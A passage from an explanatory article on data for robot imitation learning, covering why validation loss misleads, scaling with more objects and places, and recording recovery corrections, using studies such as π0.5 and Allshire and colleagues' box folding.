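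Park and Levine then ran the policies on a Tower of Hanoi task and, in each state the robot reached, asked the script for a new plan. The distance between the script's action and the policy's action in these states tracked success better than the error on held-out demonstrations did. The scale of the inputs had changed how the policies behaved in states the demonstrations didn't cover. In the version with images, they compared a policy that used images with one that used exact positions, and the policy with the lower error on held-out demonstrations had the higher error in the states the robot reached.

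The measure is still imperfect, because the policy may take a good route that differs from the script's. It also requires an expert that can supply an action in any state, as DAgger does. If the expert can't do this, a lower validation loss shows only that the policy better predicts the expert's actions in states the expert visited.

### Three meanings of "more data"

OCBench increases the number of runs from one source. Other studies that report benefits from "more data" often add something else as well.

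| Added data | Example in the maze | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| More runs | Another thousand runs from a1 with the same walls | How often the expert takes each action, and what it does in states it seldom visits |
| More configurations | Runs in mazes with other colours or walls | Which features to ignore and how to respond to the others |
| More recoveries | The move down from b2 | How to get back after a mistake |

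*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* separately varies the number of demonstrations and the number of objects or places they cover. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in the same place, and in another they used the same object in 32 places. The researchers trained policies on different subsets of the demonstrations and tested each policy on eight new objects or in eight new places, with five trials per object or place. Testers scored each step of the task, and a perfect trial earned 1.

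With eight training objects, the score on new objects was above 0.8 for both tasks, and with 32 it was above 0.9. More demonstrations per object helped when there were few objects. In the pouring task with eight objects, policies trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did much worse than those trained on all of them, but with 32 objects the difference nearly disappeared.

New places were harder than new objects, but the pattern was similar. Using all the demonstrations from each place was hardly better than using half. More places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the benefit didn't come only from having more of them.

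Performance followed roughly a power law in the number of objects or places, so each doubling had about the same proportional effect. The researchers recommend recording in as many places as possible, for example 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. For two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new places with new objects.

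Each of these policies learned a single task, and the new objects belonged to the same category as the old ones. The places differed in lighting, background and clutter, which mostly change the image rather than the movement the task requires. The results are therefore strong evidence that a policy trained on varied recordings learns what to ignore, but weaker evidence that it learns to act differently when the situation requires it.

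### Whole homes and simulated worlds

*π0.5* (2025) extended this approach to whole homes. Its robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, and generally did better when that data covered more homes. But a version trained further on LIBERO's own demonstrations, in which the objects hardly move, often failed in LIBERO-PRO when the objects' positions changed. Narrow training afterwards may therefore undo some of the benefit of varied training.

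Newer studies also find a benefit from variety. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to build simulated copies of real scenes, then varied the objects, layout, background and lighting. Policies trained on more interaction data performed better. When the amount of data was held fixed, policies trained in more varied worlds performed better in unfamiliar settings. *Teach and Grow* (2026) mentions a method for estimating which features of the environment most need further recordings, which could take less work than varying everything.

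But a dataset that is varied in one respect may not be varied in another. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that a dataset can contain many tasks without covering the physical interactions a policy will face. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) similarly argues that a policy can work in many places and still lack the precision for a delicate task.

Larger collections can also help with precise work. Allshire and colleagues compared policies for four delicate tasks, including pulling a credit card from a wallet. For each task, they trained one policy from scratch, one from a model pretrained on 3,500 hours of recordings, and one from a model pretrained on 7,000 hours. Results on every task improved with more hours of recordings. The larger collection may also have been more varied, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more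 varied data.

### Recording recoveries

Folding a cardboard box shows what recoveries can add. Allshire and colleagues' general policy never succeeded at this task on the real robot. They recorded ten more hours of box folding, with strict instructions so that everybody folded in much the same way. After training on these recordings, the policy scored only 24 per cent. It seemed to have learned the task but couldn't make the small corrections needed along the way.

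The researchers then let the robot fold boxes and took over when it got into difficulty, much as in DAgger. Each round of this added only one to one and a half hours of recordings, with people controlling the robot for about 30 per cent of the first round and 15 per cent of the second. These rounds improved the robot's progress and, according to Allshire and colleagues, were crucial for good performance. They didn't record the same amount of ordinary folding for comparison, and they expect that more of it would also have helped, though at a much higher cost.

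Another way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert, as Zhang and colleagues did with random noise. The dataset must contain the action the expert intended, not the disturbed action the robot carried out. In HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic at noise levels where training on the intended actions improved the policy. The dataset should also include undisturbed runs. Noise gradually shifts the robot's route, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs may learn the expert's normal route poorly.

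New recordings can also introduce a new shortcut. Allshire and colleagues recorded the original box-folding demonstrations inside a cage and the corrections outside it. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because it could use the cage to tell the two kinds of data apart. They got better results from a mixture of 80 per cent earlier data, 10 per cent corrections and 10 per cent from the rest of the same runs, which showed the robot working normally without a cage.
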